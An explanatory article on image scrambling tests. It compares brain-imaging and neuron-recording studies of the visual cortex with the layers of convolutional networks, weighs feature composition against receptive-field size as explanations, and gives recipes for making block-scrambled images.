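# Image scrambling tests across the layers of convolutional networks

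## What the scrambling test is and what it is meant to show

An image scrambling test measures how the response to a picture changes as an experimenter breaks the picture up. Neuroscientists have used such tests since the 1990s to study how people recognise objects. They show a person in a brain scanner a photograph of an object such as a car, then versions of it cut into smaller and smaller shuffled pieces, and record where in the visual cortex the response drops. In *A sequence of object‐processing stages revealed by fMRI*, Grill‐Spector, Kushnir and colleagues (1998) compared images of faces, animals and man-made objects with versions scrambled into 1,024 elements. An experimenter can feed the same pictures to a convolutional network, a kind of artificial neural network whose design goes back to findings about the visual cortex, and measure the response at every layer.

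Coggan, Allen and colleagues (2017) explain the reasoning behind the test in *Differences in selectivity to natural images in early visual areas (V1–V3)*. A scrambled image keeps the low-level properties of the original but lacks the higher-order combinations of features found in natural images. A detector of short edges should therefore respond about as much to a scrambled car as to an intact one, while anything that depends on a wheel sitting under a door should respond less. If the loss grows from early layers to deep ones, that could mean the deep layers put features together, but it is hard to be sure because their units also cover more of the picture.

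### Convolutional networks

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional network processes this grid with filters, which are small grids of weights, for example three pixels by three. At a given position, the network multiplies each pixel value under the filter by the matching weight and adds up the products to get a single number. A filter with positive weights down its left side and negative weights down its right gives a large number at a vertical edge where a bright door meets a dark shadow to its right, and a number near zero on blank paintwork. The network applies the same filter at every position of the image.

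Rectification then replaces every negative number with zero. The result is a feature map, a grid that records where the pattern occurs and how strongly. Pooling shrinks the map, typically by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood, so the map still shows the edge but locates it less precisely. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, describes modern networks as several rounds of these three steps.

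A layer holds many filters, each with its own feature map. A unit is one filter at one position, and its response (or activation) is the number it produces there. Filters in the second layer run over the feature maps of the first layer instead of over pixels, so their weights can favour combinations such as a corner, made of a vertical edge with a horizontal edge above it. A few fully connected layers follow the last round, and each of their units takes input from the whole layer before. The final layer has one unit for each category. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's labelling errors. AlexNet, the eight-layer network that made the approach famous in 2012, learned to sort images into a thousand categories by training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs.

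Stacking layers enlarges the region of the image on which a unit depends. With three-by-three filters, a first-layer unit depends on nine pixels. A second-layer unit reads nine neighbouring first-layer units, whose patches overlap, so it depends on a square of five by five pixels. In the third layer the square is seven by seven. Pooling makes the region grow faster, because neighbouring positions in a pooled map lie further apart in the image. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, call this region the unit's receptive field and note that extra layers add to its size, while sub-sampling multiplies it. Near the top of a typical network, the field can cover most of a car in a photograph, or the whole photograph.

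A unit's theoretical receptive field is all the pixels that could affect it. Filter sizes and strides (the steps by which a filter moves) completely determine this field, and *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) provides derivations and a software library for computing it. In practice, the pixels do not affect the unit equally, because a pixel at the centre of the field reaches it by many paths through the intermediate layers and a pixel at the edge by very few. Luo and colleagues showed that the effective receptive field, the part with a non-negligible influence on the response, is only a fraction of the theoretical one.

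### The ventral stream

In the brain, object recognition depends on the ventral stream, a chain of visual areas that runs from V1 at the back of the head through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex. In the usual account, summarised in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Güçlü and van Gerven, 2014), neurons in the early areas have small receptive fields and respond to simple features such as the orientation of an edge. Neurons further along have larger fields, tolerate more change in the image and can be selective for complex shapes. Receptive fields in primates also grow towards the periphery of the visual field, according to mapping studies described in *FOVI* (2026).

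Convolutional networks resemble the visual cortex partly because their design draws on research into it. In the mid-twentieth century, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found "simple" cells in the cat's V1 that respond to a bar at one orientation and place, and "complex" cells that respond to the same bar at several nearby places. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima modeled the two types as alternating stages of a computer model, the Neocognitron. The filter and pooling steps of today's networks derive from those stages, and researchers commonly treat each round of filtering, rectification and pooling as a rough stand-in for one visual area.

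Güçlü and van Gerven also measured the correspondence between network layers and visual areas. They tried to predict how each voxel (a small cube of tissue in the scan) in one person's brain responded to natural photographs, using each layer of an eight-layer network in turn. The best-predicting layer was on average 1.8 for voxels in V1, 2.3 in V2, 3.0 in V4 and 4.9 in the lateral occipital complex. Malach, Reppas and colleagues (1995) had described this last, object-related region in *Object-related activity revealed by functional magnetic resonance imaging in human occipital cortex*. The match is loose, since only 13% of the voxels in that person's occipital cortex were predictable enough to analyse. But the layers follow the same order as the visual areas, which is a reason to try a test devised for the brain on the network.

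### Three ways to take a car apart

Picture a photograph of a car from the side, filling most of the frame, with two wheels below and a row of windows above.

- **Block scrambling** cuts the photograph into equal squares and shuffles them, with more and smaller squares at each step of the series.
- **Phase scrambling** treats the photograph as a sum of striped wave patterns and shifts each pattern by a random amount while keeping its strength, so that the car dissolves into a cloudy texture with the same mixture of coarse and fine contrast.
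- **Fragment recombination** takes recognisable pieces of the car, such as a wheel, a door or a window, and shows them alone or in new arrangements.

These methods destroy different things. Block scrambling leaves everything inside each square untouched, so the size of the squares determines the size of the features that survive. When the car is cut into four quarters, both wheels are still whole, although a wheel may now sit above a window. With sixty-four squares, the cuts run through the wheels. With a thousand, little is left except short stretches of edge and patches of paint. Full phase scrambling removes the car's contours without cutting the image. Fragment recombination keeps the parts intact and changes only which parts appear together or where they are placed, so it tests most directly whether arrangement matters.

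### The composition account

The scrambling test examines the claim that deep layers detect larger features built from smaller ones. Early units would respond to edges, later units to wheels made of curves, and still later units to cars made of wheels, windows and doors. Strictly, feature composition means that a unit depends on several simpler features *standing in a particular spatial relation*. If so, a car unit should respond less as soon as the photograph is cut into quarters and rearranged, because the wheels are no longer below the windows. A wheel unit should keep responding until the cuts reach the wheels, and an edge unit until the pieces are very small. The deeper the layer, the sooner and more steeply its average response should fall.

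That picture is still the standard one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) lists composing small features into larger ones among the things that convolution does by design. However, the design only makes composition possible. A second-layer filter always combines first-layer outputs somehow, but whether training produces weights that require a particular arrangement has to be tested.

Some units do depend on how an object's parts are arranged. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined individual connection weights in InceptionV1, an image-classification network. In a mid-to-late layer they found a car unit whose weights favour wheels at the bottom of its input window and car windows at the top. They also traced a group of dog-head units through several layers and found that the network detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately before merging them. This surprised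 them somewhat, because the network could have used units that respond to a "jumble" of eyes, fur and snout in any position.

Those are hand-picked cases, and Olah and colleagues report that the field is divided over how typical they are. Sceptics argue that networks rely mainly on texture and local structure, and researchers lack clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector whose response happens to correlate with an object. The layer after the car unit has no dedicated car unit, because the network spreads the car feature over units that mostly respond to dogs. Tracing weights one unit at a time is slow, and much of the appeal of a scrambling test is that it covers a whole layer at once.

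### The receptive-field account

A rival explanation is receptive field size, which requires no composition. Cuts are more likely to run through a larger receptive field, so the unit's input changes at a coarser stage of the series, whatever the unit does with that input.

Scrambling also barely changes the total response of a layer with small fields, because the same filter runs at every position. If an early unit's field lies inside one square of the cut-up car and the shuffle moves that square, another unit receives the same patch and gives the same response. But when a deep unit's field is wider than a square, every position its filter can occupy contains a seam between pieces that were not next to each other in the photograph.

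Imagine a network with a single layer, in which some filters are ten pixels wide and others a hundred, all matched to patterns that occur in intact photographs. If the image of the car is scrambled in squares fifty pixels wide, about two in three of the ten-pixel fields still lie wholly inside a square, but none of the hundred-pixel fields do. The large filters would very probably lose more of their response than the small ones. A plot of response against filter size would then look much like evidence for composition, even though no unit in this network uses the output of any other. The hundred-pixel filters are sensitive to the arrangement of pixels, whereas the composition account concerns features that earlier layers have already detected.

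The jumble detector is a harder case because it does use earlier features. Such a unit might respond to wheels, windows and door handles anywhere in its receptive field and in any order. On intact photographs it would respond like a car unit. Fine scrambling lowers its response too, because the cuts slice up the wheels. If its field is smaller than the photograph, scrambling also moves pieces of road and sky into a field that had contained only car. Neither loss reflects sensitivity to how the parts were arranged. The jumble detector should differ most from a true car unit under the coarsest scrambling, which leaves the parts whole and changes only their places, and then only if the field is large enough to hold all of them.

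### Why the two are hard to separate

In every ordinary convolutional network, receptive fields grow with depth because each added layer widens them. Lindsay lists the growth of receptive fields and of feature complexity among the parallels between networks and the visual system, but warns that all of these parallels were built in and so cannot by themselves validate the network as a model. A large field is also logically necessary for composing large features, since a unit cannot detect that wheels are below windows unless its field covers both. An experimenter who shrinks the field to rule out the rival account may therefore remove the composition as well.

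Receptive-field size also complicates scrambling tests in the brain. *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates* (Rust and DiCarlo, 2010) compared how well images could be told apart from the activity of neurons in V4 and in the inferior temporal cortex. Its scrambles altered images statistically instead of cutting them into squares. The two populations did about equally well on natural images, but scrambling hurt performance much more in the inferior temporal cortex. In both areas, sensitivity to scrambling was proportional to receptive-field size. Rust and DiCarlo took this to suggest that neurons with larger fields implement more conjunctions of features. That is reasonable, but a proportional relation is also roughly what one would expect if field size alone determined sensitivity to scrambling.

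Measures of complexity may also depend on field size. Güçlü and van Gerven measured the complexity of what each network layer represents by the compressed file size of a visualisation, and found that it rose with depth. A visualisation that covers more of the image has more room for detail, so part of that rise may come from the wider field.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same design controls for the size of their theoretical receptive fields, but not their effective ones. Luo and colleagues found that in some deep networks the effective fields start small and grow during training. A steeper decline in the trained network could therefore mean that it has learned to compose features, or only that its units draw on more of the image than before.

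### Response and recognition

How strongly a layer responds does not determine whether the network still labels the picture "car". The label depends on which unit in the final layer has the highest response, so it would stay the same if scrambling halved all thousand of those responses. The average response of a deep layer could also hold steady while activity shifted from units that favour cars to units that favour lorries, which would make the label wrong.

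Much of the work on scrambled images and networks measures labelling, and its findings do not automatically apply to the responses of individual layers. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), for example, includes a control for the artificial edges that block scrambling creates. The experimenters shuffled an image on a grid of size 2, 4 or 8, cut out the two-pixel-wide strips along the block boundaries, and laid them over the intact original. This produced a picture with visible grid lines and every part in its place. They concluded that shuffling reduces labelling performance mainly by disrupting local spatial structure, not by adding grid lines, though the overlay also interrupts some contours slightly. That is reassuring for measurements of accuracy, but the same grid lines could still considerably raise the response of an early layer full of edge detectors without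 affecting the label.

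## The brain studies that supply the test

In 1995, Malach and colleagues looked for the stages between local feature analysis and object recognition in the human visual cortex. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The signal is slow and coarse because each voxel pools a very large number of neurons over several seconds. They found the lateral occipital complex at the side of the occipital lobe, next to an area that processes motion. The complex responded more to pictures of objects than to a wide range of textures.

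Much of the study went into ruling out uninteresting differences between objects and textures as the explanation. One possible difference was the power spectrum, which is how much contrast a picture contains at each level of fineness. The experimenters made textures with the same power spectrum as the objects but random phases, and the region still responded more strongly to the objects. It responded about equally whether people held their gaze still or looked around the picture, and a fourfold change in size made no difference. It also responded about as strongly to unfamiliar abstract sculptures as to famous faces and common objects, which is why Malach and colleagues placed it before the final, semantic stage of recognition.

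They also used a visual illusion. A portrait reduced to large uniform squares is hard to recognise, but blurring the picture makes the face easier to recognise by removing the sharp edges of the squares. Blurring such pictures raised the response of the lateral occipital complex. Blur adds no information about the object, so the extra response seems to have come from the object becoming easier to recognise.

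### Cutting the pictures into smaller and smaller blocks

Comparing objects with textures does not show how much of an object has to stay intact. Grill-Spector and colleagues therefore scanned twelve people while showing them pictures cut into 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 blocks, in grids from four by four to thirty-two by thirty-two. Early visual areas are retinotopic, meaning that neighbouring places in the visual field activate neighbouring places in the cortex. To measure how far each region still depended on location, the researchers also showed pictures in only the left, right, upper or lower half of the visual field.

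The responses of V1, V2 and V3 did not fall at any level of scrambling. In V4v, the ventral part of V4, the response fell at 256 blocks. The lateral occipital complex was more sensitive to scrambling. Its response fell at 64 blocks, though at 16 blocks it was still 82 ± 18% of the response to the intact picture. Dependence on location, by contrast, was strong in V1 to V3, still present in V4v and nearly absent in the lateral occipital complex.

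In 28% of the voxels in the complex, the response at 16 blocks fell to 32% of its intact level. If the 82% is an average over all the voxels, the other 72% must have lost almost nothing at that level (0.28 × 32 + 0.72 × 101 ≈ 82). The regional average would then describe neither group well, and the same could happen to an average over all the units in a network layer.

Cutting up and rearranging a picture also adds fine detail and visible grid lines. If the series is shown in a fixed order, people may tire as it goes on, or recognise a scrambled car because they have just seen the intact one. Grill‐Spector and colleagues filtered the pictures to deal with the difference in power spectrum, used a grid to check the effect of the lines, and controlled the order of presentation. These controls make it unlikely that the loss in the lateral occipital complex was merely a reaction to extra edges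 or to boredom.

### Why the authors inferred fragments

Most of the lateral occipital complex kept responding when pictures were scrambled into 16 blocks, but the response dropped at 64 blocks. If the region stored whole objects as templates, its response should have collapsed at 16 blocks, and if it registered only edges, it should have held up at 64 and beyond, as V1's does. Each of the 16 blocks is a quarter as wide as the picture, large enough to hold most of a wheel or a window, while each of the 64 is half that width. Grill‐Spector and colleagues concluded that the region represents fragments of objects, larger than an edge and smaller than a car.

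That is a good argument about the size of the features but a weaker one about composition, and it mostly counts against the strongest version of the composition account. Whatever kept 82% of its response to sixteen shuffled blocks did not need the parts to be in their places, and a jumble detector would behave similarly. The 28% minority is a better candidate for sensitivity to the arrangement of a whole object, but the cuts may have damaged some larger part that those neurons needed, such as the front end of the car.

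In *A hierarchical axis of object processing stages in the human visual cortex*, Lerner and colleagues (2001) broke pictures of faces and cars into an increasing number of parts and mapped sensitivity to scrambling across the cortex, rather than only in a few predefined areas. Sensitivity increased in bands from the back of the brain towards the front, starting in the early visual areas and continuing through V4 into the lateral occipital complex. The most sensitive regions tended to lie furthest forward in that complex, and breaking a picture into 16 parts was enough to lower their response significantly.

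This posterior-to-anterior axis is the scrambling gradient that people have in mind when they run the test on a network. It suggests that the lateral occipital complex is part of the gradient, with areas nearer the front needing larger fragments. It doesn't answer the objection about parts and places, since a region's response could drop when the picture is cut into 16 parts either because the region needs a whole face or because it needs a piece of a face bigger than a sixteenth of the picture.

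### Early areas can respond more to scrambled pictures

Scrambling often changes V1's response considerably, contrary to the simplest version of the gradient, in which scrambling leaves V1 unaffected and increasingly reduces the response in later areas. In their 2017 experiment, Coggan and colleagues showed 21 people intact and scrambled pictures of bottles, chairs, faces, houses and shoes. They divided each picture into an eight-by-eight grid of windows and phase-scrambled each window separately. The scrambled pictures produced a stronger response than the intact ones in V1, V2 and V3. Attention is a poor explanation for this difference, because the participants, who had to press a button whenever a red dot appeared, caught over 99% of the dots with both kinds of picture.

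Coggan and colleagues also write that in the 1998 block-scrambling results, V1 to V3 responded more to every scrambled version than to the intact picture, V4 responded most to intermediate levels of scrambling, and only higher areas responded most to the intact picture. So it is true that responses in the early areas "did not fall" with scrambling, but this leaves out that they rose.

In their own data, the extra response to scrambled pictures was smaller in V3 than in V1 or V2, which did not differ from each other. They interpret this as a first sign of selectivity for natural images. That may be right, but V3 would also show a smaller preference for scrambled pictures if it were just less sensitive to whatever excites V1.

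Phase scrambling increased V1's response in the 2017 study, but other experiments have found a decrease or no change. *Sparsely distributed contours dominate extra-striate responses to complex scenes* (2008) compares two of them. Rainer and colleagues found that phase-scrambled scenes produced a weaker response than the originals in the V1 of anaesthetised macaques, whereas Olman and colleagues found no effect on V1. According to the 2008 paper, the difference is most likely due to the choice of pictures. Olman's group used many heavily textured forest scenes, which are close to textures even before scrambling, while Rainer's used scenes rich in objects and contours.

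A comparison of early and late stages can show a steep gradient either because scrambling lowers the late response or because it raises the early one. In the 2017 data, scrambling raised the V1 response, so an index that subtracts the scrambled response from the intact one would be negative there. A later area that did not react to scrambling at all would then score as more "object-selective" than V1.

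### A falling gradient in the pigeon

The early rise has a fairly well understood cause when a picture is cut into blocks. Clark, Chilcott and Colombo (2022), in *The effect of progressive image scrambling on neuronal responses*, note that strong responses in early visual cortex accompany the high spatial frequencies that the new edges add. They recorded from single neurons in ten pigeons while the birds looked at a human face, a pigeon's face, some grain and a basketball, each shown intact and cut into 20, 80, 208 and 1,209 segments.

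The recordings came from three regions of the pathway that pigeons use for objects at close range. The anterior entopallium connects to the mesopallium ventrolaterale in the layers above it. The third region, part of the nidopallium, gets its visual input mainly from the *posterior* entopallium, so it is not simply the next step after the other two. Clark and colleagues fitted a line to firing rate against level of scrambling. The average slope was +0.43 in the entopallium, +0.67 in the mesopallium and −1.19 in the nidopallium. Without the region labels, these slopes would roughly resemble the primate result, with early regions responding more strongly to scrambled pictures and a late one responding more strongly to intact pictures.

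Clark and colleagues doubt that neurons in the nidopallium recognise the shape of an object such as a basketball. Only 4 of the 44 visually responsive neurons there responded most strongly to intact objects and progressively less with scrambling, compared with 35 of 40 in earlier recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. They think it more likely that the nidopallial neurons respond most strongly to low spatial frequencies, which scrambling disrupts. A region's response could also decline because the signals reaching it change. They warn that block scrambling generally removes global shape and low spatial frequencies together, while adding local edges and high spatial frequencies together, so responses to the scrambled series cannot separate these effects. They recommend filtering the pictures to particular frequency bands in future experiments.

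The experimenters had matched the average spectra of the four originals before scrambling, so those spectra were not the cause. Matching the intact pictures does not correct for what the cuts add afterwards.

### The strength of a response and its pattern

All the results so far concern a region's average response, which can hide a change in which voxels are active. Researchers therefore also compare patterns of activity across voxels. A common method is to correlate the patterns that two pictures of bottles produce, do the same for a bottle and a chair, and subtract the second correlation from the first. A large difference means that the region has a distinctive pattern for bottles.

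On this measure, the 2017 experiment gave a clearer sign of selectivity than it had on response strength. Patterns in V3 were more distinctive for intact categories than for scrambled ones, although V3 responded more strongly to the scrambled pictures. V1 and V2 showed no such advantage, but scrambling still changed the similarities between categories in V1. Coggan and colleagues compared the whole table of these similarities across areas and image types. The table for intact pictures in V1 correlated at 0.99 with the table for intact pictures in V2, but at only 0.63 with the table for scrambled pictures in V1.

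Neural response patterns can also survive scrambling far better than recognition does. Coggan, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Category-selective patterns of neural response in the ventral visual pathway*, used the same five categories and phase-scrambled the pictures either globally, across the whole picture at once, or locally, within each window of an eight-by-eight grid. In a separate naming task, people correctly identified 98.4% of the intact pictures, 6.9% of the locally scrambled ones and 0.8% of the globally scrambled ones.

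In the scanner, 22 other people nevertheless produced category patterns for the locally scrambled pictures that closely resembled those for intact objects. The similarity tables for locally scrambled and intact pictures correlated at 0.88, against 0.53 for globally scrambled and intact pictures. Removing the voxels that overlapped with V1 to V4 and other retinotopic regions barely changed the correlation for local scrambling (0.86). Across four slices of the ventral stream, ordered from back to front, that correlation was between 0.83 and 0.92 in the first three and dropped to 0.62 in the last, which fits the idea of a gradient.

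So a brain region can keep most of its category structure even when hardly anyone can name the pictures. One reason is that local scrambling leaves contrast in the window where it was, which preserves the object's rough outline, so a scrambled shoe still fills a shoe-shaped part of the screen. The authors think that basic image properties, including this spatial envelope, organise the ventral stream more than categories do. They also estimated the highest correlation that noise in the data would allow, and the correlation for locally scrambled images was significantly lower. Local scrambling therefore removed something that matters to the response, which could be the relations between neighbouring edges and not necessarily the category.

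Response strength showed a different pattern in the same experiment. Averaged over the ventral stream, it was highest for the globally scrambled pictures and about equal for the locally scrambled and intact ones, so this measure alone would have shown no preference for objects. However, every participant saw the globally scrambled pictures in the first scan, the locally scrambled ones in the second and the intact ones in the third, so that nobody would know the categories in advance. Some of the higher response to the globally scrambled pictures may be due to their coming first, which is the kind of effect that the order control in the 1998 study was meant to exclude.

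Single neurons in macaques show something similar. *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* (2023) compared ordinary pictures with texforms, synthetic versions that keep some texture and coarse form but that people cannot recognise. Neurons in V1 and V4 that responded strongly to a picture tended to respond strongly to its texform. In both areas, the average response was slightly higher to the unaltered picture in nearly all sessions, so a small preference for intact pictures does not require a late visual area.

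### Neurons in V4 between photograph and texture

The early human studies first saw a loss in V4, so it is a natural place to study individual neurons. *Responses of neurons in macaque V4 to object and texture images* describes a set of images that runs continuously from photographs of natural and man-made scenes to scrambled textures. Lieber et al. (2025) give the main results in a conference abstract, *Selectivity of neurons in macaque V4 for object and texture images*. The experimenters measured a photograph's texture statistics separately within regions of a chosen size, then synthesised a new image that matched them. With small regions the new image stays close to the photograph, and with one large region only the texture is left.

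On average, the V4 neurons responded as strongly to the scrambled images as to the photographs. But when Lieber's group trained classifiers to tell images apart from the activity of the whole population, the classifiers did 50% better with pairs of photographs than with pairs of scrambled images. Removing the structure of the photographs had changed which neurons responded to which picture.

Classifiers could separate photographs from scrambled images but had trouble separating lightly scrambled images from fully scrambled ones. Small distortions therefore removed much of what distinguishes a photograph in V4, and further scrambling made comparatively little difference. Standard measures of image similarity did not show this pattern, but a measure based on a convolutional network did after it was trained to predict how degraded an image looks to people. This pattern is hard to reconcile with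 a detector whose response falls gradually as more cuts enter its receptive field, although the synthetic images differ too much from shuffled blocks for a direct comparison with the 1998 curve.

In *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied where in V4 the neurons that prefer photographs and those that prefer scrambles lie. Lieber's group had tested each neuron with a core set of 20 natural images. To test many more images, Bian and colleagues used a "digital twin", a convolutional network that earlier researchers had fitted to recordings from three macaques viewing tens of thousands of natural images. Each of its 3,048 outputs predicts the activity of a patch of V4 about a tenth of a millimetre across, containing roughly a hundred neurons.

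In the model, patches that prefer outlined shapes to flat textures also tend to prefer shaded, solid-looking objects to flat ones, and photographs of objects to scrambled versions of them. Patches that prefer texture tend to prefer flat surfaces. The two groups form interleaved clusters. If real V4 is like this, an average over the area would combine patches that respond less to scrambled images with patches that respond more, and could show little change, as Lieber's average did. About a quarter of the sites (787) switched between preferring solid and flat objects when the experimenters defined solidity by texture as well as shading, so these labels depend a good deal on the stimuli.

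The digital twin also provides only weak evidence about whether brains and convolutional networks respond to scrambling in the same way, because it is itself a convolutional network. It learned from natural photographs, so its responses to scrambled ones are extrapolations, and nobody has yet checked them against real neurons at this scale.

### Letting the neurons choose the pictures

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used neural responses to guide the choice of images, whereas every study described so far began with pictures that the experimenter had picked. They recorded from a site in a macaque's V1, V4 or posterior inferior temporal cortex while a computer showed synthetic images. A search algorithm kept the images that raised the firing rate, varied them and tested the new versions. The images came from two generators run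 side by side. DeePSim produces texture-like patterns without coherent objects, and BigGAN produces realistic pictures of objects.

| Area | Successful runs with texture-like images | Successful runs with object-like images |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferior temporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

A run counted as a success if the site's firing rate rose significantly above its starting level. The advantage of textures over objects disappeared by the posterior inferior temporal cortex, but objects did not do better than textures. Likewise, the texture-like final images drove V1 and V4 more strongly, but there was no significant difference in the inferior temporal sites.

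BigGAN may have been at a disadvantage in the early areas for reasons unrelated to how neurons there respond to objects. It is much less flexible than DeePSim and produces object-like images whatever the target, so it may be unable to draw the plain pattern that a V1 neuron responds to best. The trend across areas is still informative because the same two generators were used in all three.

The inferior temporal sites usually responded most strongly to local features. For one site, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird standing on grass, with a similar curved edge in its neck. The site fired about equally to both. Wang and Ponce conclude that these neurons respond to motifs that textures and objects can share, rather than holding templates of whole objects. These motifs are very close to the fragments of 1998. The statistical support is clear, but the effect is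 modest. When they mapped which part of an image best accounted for a site's responses, the maps from the two generators correlated at a median of 0.13 for the same site and about zero for different sites.

Timing complicates the comparison with a network. Inferior temporal sites at first responded more to the texture-like images and later came to favour object-based features, within the response to a picture shown for a tenth of a second. An fMRI signal adds the two phases together. Part of the human gradient may therefore reflect late processing, perhaps through feedback from other areas, whereas an ordinary convolutional network makes a single pass from input to output. Wang and Ponce also ran the search on units in artificial networks and did not find the shift they saw along the ventral stream. The texture-like images drew stronger responses at every layer they tested, including the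 last.

### Field size in the cortex

The human studies show that later parts of the ventral stream need larger intact pieces of a picture to maintain their response. Growing receptive fields remain a rival explanation here too, since the lateral occipital complex has almost no retinotopy, which is a sign of large fields.

The 16-block result, however, puts some limit on how much field size can explain. At that level of scrambling, a field wider than a quarter of the picture always contains a seam. If a seam were enough to disrupt a neuron, the lateral occipital complex should have lost much more than 18% of its response. So large fields alone do not make a region fragile, and what the neurons respond to within those fields must matter. A neuron that responds to a single wheel anywhere in a wide field, for example, would be quite robust to coarse scrambling. This argument assumes that most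 of the fields were that wide, which the block series did not measure.

Neurophysiologists have separated the two factors more directly at an earlier step, from V1 to V2. In 2013 they recorded from 102 V1 neurons and 103 V2 neurons in anaesthetised macaques. They compared responses to synthetic textures, which copy the correlations between edges in a natural texture, with responses to noise that has only the same power spectrum. The textures produced a significantly stronger response than the noise in 63% of V2 neurons and 15% of V1 neurons. Because receptive fields are larger in V2, they repeated the comparison on subsets of neurons with the same average field size. The difference between the areas shrank by only 9%. Within each area, neurons with larger fields showed no greater preference for the textures.

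*Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* (2025) reports the same division with 58 recording sites in V1, 120 in V2 and 108 in V4: naturalistic structure often affects responses in V2 and V4, but not in V1. This is decent evidence that V2 responds to combinations of the features that V1 detects, for reasons other than its larger receptive fields. These combinations repeat across the image, as in bark or gravel, so the result provides little evidence about responses to the arrangement of object parts, such as wheels under windows. V2's preference for naturalistic structure can also disappear with other stimuli. In 2017, Coggan and colleagues were surprised to find that V1 and V2 responded similarly to scrambled objects. They suggest that objects may lack the regular structure of the synthetic textures.

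Matching neurons for receptive field size is much harder in the lateral occipital complex, where each voxel pools many neurons whose receptive fields overlap and may differ greatly. Until someone does this, the human gradient could reflect neurons that assemble objects from parts, neurons that collect parts in any order, or a mixture of the two that changes from the back of the brain to the front.

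## Making the scrambled images

An ordinary convolutional network responds to each image independently of the ones before it, so the order of presentation, which the brain studies had to control, doesn't matter. Any other difference between an intact and a scrambled image can still affect the network's response, including unintended differences. Each scrambling method introduces its own unintended differences, so what a drop in response can mean depends largely on which series of scrambled images is used.

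The recipes below assume a square colour image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for networks trained on ImageNet. Each recipe ends with the network's usual normalisation of pixel values, which is the same for every image.

### Block scrambling

1. Cut the image into n × n equal squares and number them.
2. Draw a random permutation of the numbers.
3. Copy each square, with its three colour channels together, to the place that the permutation gives it.
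4. Repeat with several permutations for each picture and average the responses. Save the random seed, so that every network gets the same images.

A width of 224 pixels is convenient because 4, 8, 16 and 32 all divide it evenly.

| Squares per side | Squares in total | Width of a square | Pixels that touch a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 56 pixels | 5% |
| 8 | 64 | 28 pixels | 12% |
| 16 | 256 | 14 pixels | 25% |
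| 32 | 1,024 | 7 pixels | 48% |

Shuffling keeps every pixel value, so it preserves the picture's brightness, overall contrast and colours, which can reveal a good deal about its category. In *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, Erukude (2024) trained VGG16, a 16-layer network, on shuffled pictures. On a collection with seven categories, such as cats, flowers and aeroplanes, the network labelled 85% of intact pictures correctly. A new copy trained on pictures shuffled pixel by pixel still got 40% right, against 14% for guessing. On Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell to the 10% expected from guessing when single pixels were shuffled, but was 28% when squares of 16 pixels were shuffled. How much information about the category survives therefore depends on the pictures, and a category with a typical colour, such as bananas,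 is a poor choice for the test.

A random permutation leaves an average of one square in its original place, whatever the grid size. That square is a sixteenth of the picture in the coarsest grid and a tiny fraction of it in the finest. About 37% of random permutations move every square, so the simplest remedy is to redraw until one of these comes up. Some squares also keep a neighbour by chance. In a four-by-four grid, an average of 1.2 of the 24 shared borders survive. An experimenter can reject permutations that preserve any of them.

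Another option is to shuffle small squares only within each quarter of the picture. This destroys a car's wheels but leaves their pieces below those of the windows. It therefore separates damage to the parts from damage to the overall layout, which an ordinary block series always causes together.

#### Staying inside the outline

If an image shows a car on a plain background, shuffling squares across the whole image moves pieces of the car into the empty corners and empty squares into the middle, where the car was. Freud, Culham and colleagues (2017), in *The large-scale organization of shape processing in the ventral and dorsal pathways*, list this loss of separation between figure and background among the method's limitations, along with broken contours.

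One remedy is to shuffle only the squares that lie wholly inside the object's outline. The car then keeps its position, size and silhouette. But a silhouette may be enough to activate a deep unit, and this method hardly works on coarse grids, because a car 200 pixels long and 80 pixels high has room for at most three whole squares of 56 pixels. For coarse grids, it's better to crop the photograph so tightly that the object fills the frame.

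#### New edges at the cuts

Echavarria, Nasr and Tootell (2016), in *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces*, point out that grid scrambling adds straight edges of varying contrast throughout the picture and shortens and scatters the original ones. The last column of the table gives a sense of how many edges the cuts add. It is also the share of positions where a three-by-three filter straddles a cut, almost half at the finest level. Experimenters have three main remedies, but none fully solves the problem.

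Blurring every image, including the intact ones, softens the edges between shuffled squares. The blur has to come after the shuffle, because cutting up a blurred image creates new sharp edges. Blurring still leaves a step in brightness where, for example, a square of bright sky lands next to a square of dark tyre. Every image also loses fine detail that early layers respond to. With 7-pixel squares, a blur strong enough to hide the edges also mixes neighbouring squares together.

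Drawing the same grid on every image gives the intact and scrambled versions equal numbers of straight lines and covers the cuts. Lines two pixels wide hide 5% of the picture on the coarsest grid, which is acceptable, but 48% on the finest, which is too much for the unscrambled version to count as intact. Strong lines can also shrink the modulation index. If they add the same amount to the response to both versions, the sum of the two responses grows while their difference stays the same. Drawing the lines in a grey close to the picture's average brightness keeps this effect small.

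The cuts between squares do not always line up with the network's pooling windows. VGG16 halves the width and height of its feature maps five times, each time by pooling two-by-two windows. With 56-pixel squares, every cut falls between pooling windows in the first three of these stages. With 28-pixel squares this holds for two stages, and with 14-pixel squares for one. With 7-pixel squares, half of the cuts run through the middle of pooling windows even in the first stage. Alignment therefore varies with both depth and level of scrambling, the two variables that the test compares.

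Jittering the grid breaks this link. Each jitter shifts the picture by a random number of pixels in each direction, scrambles it, and shifts it back. Pixels pushed off one side wrap around to the other. Averaging over many shifts evens out the alignment. The wrapping joins opposite edges of the picture inside some squares, which does no harm on a plain background but adds another seam to a photograph that fills the frame.

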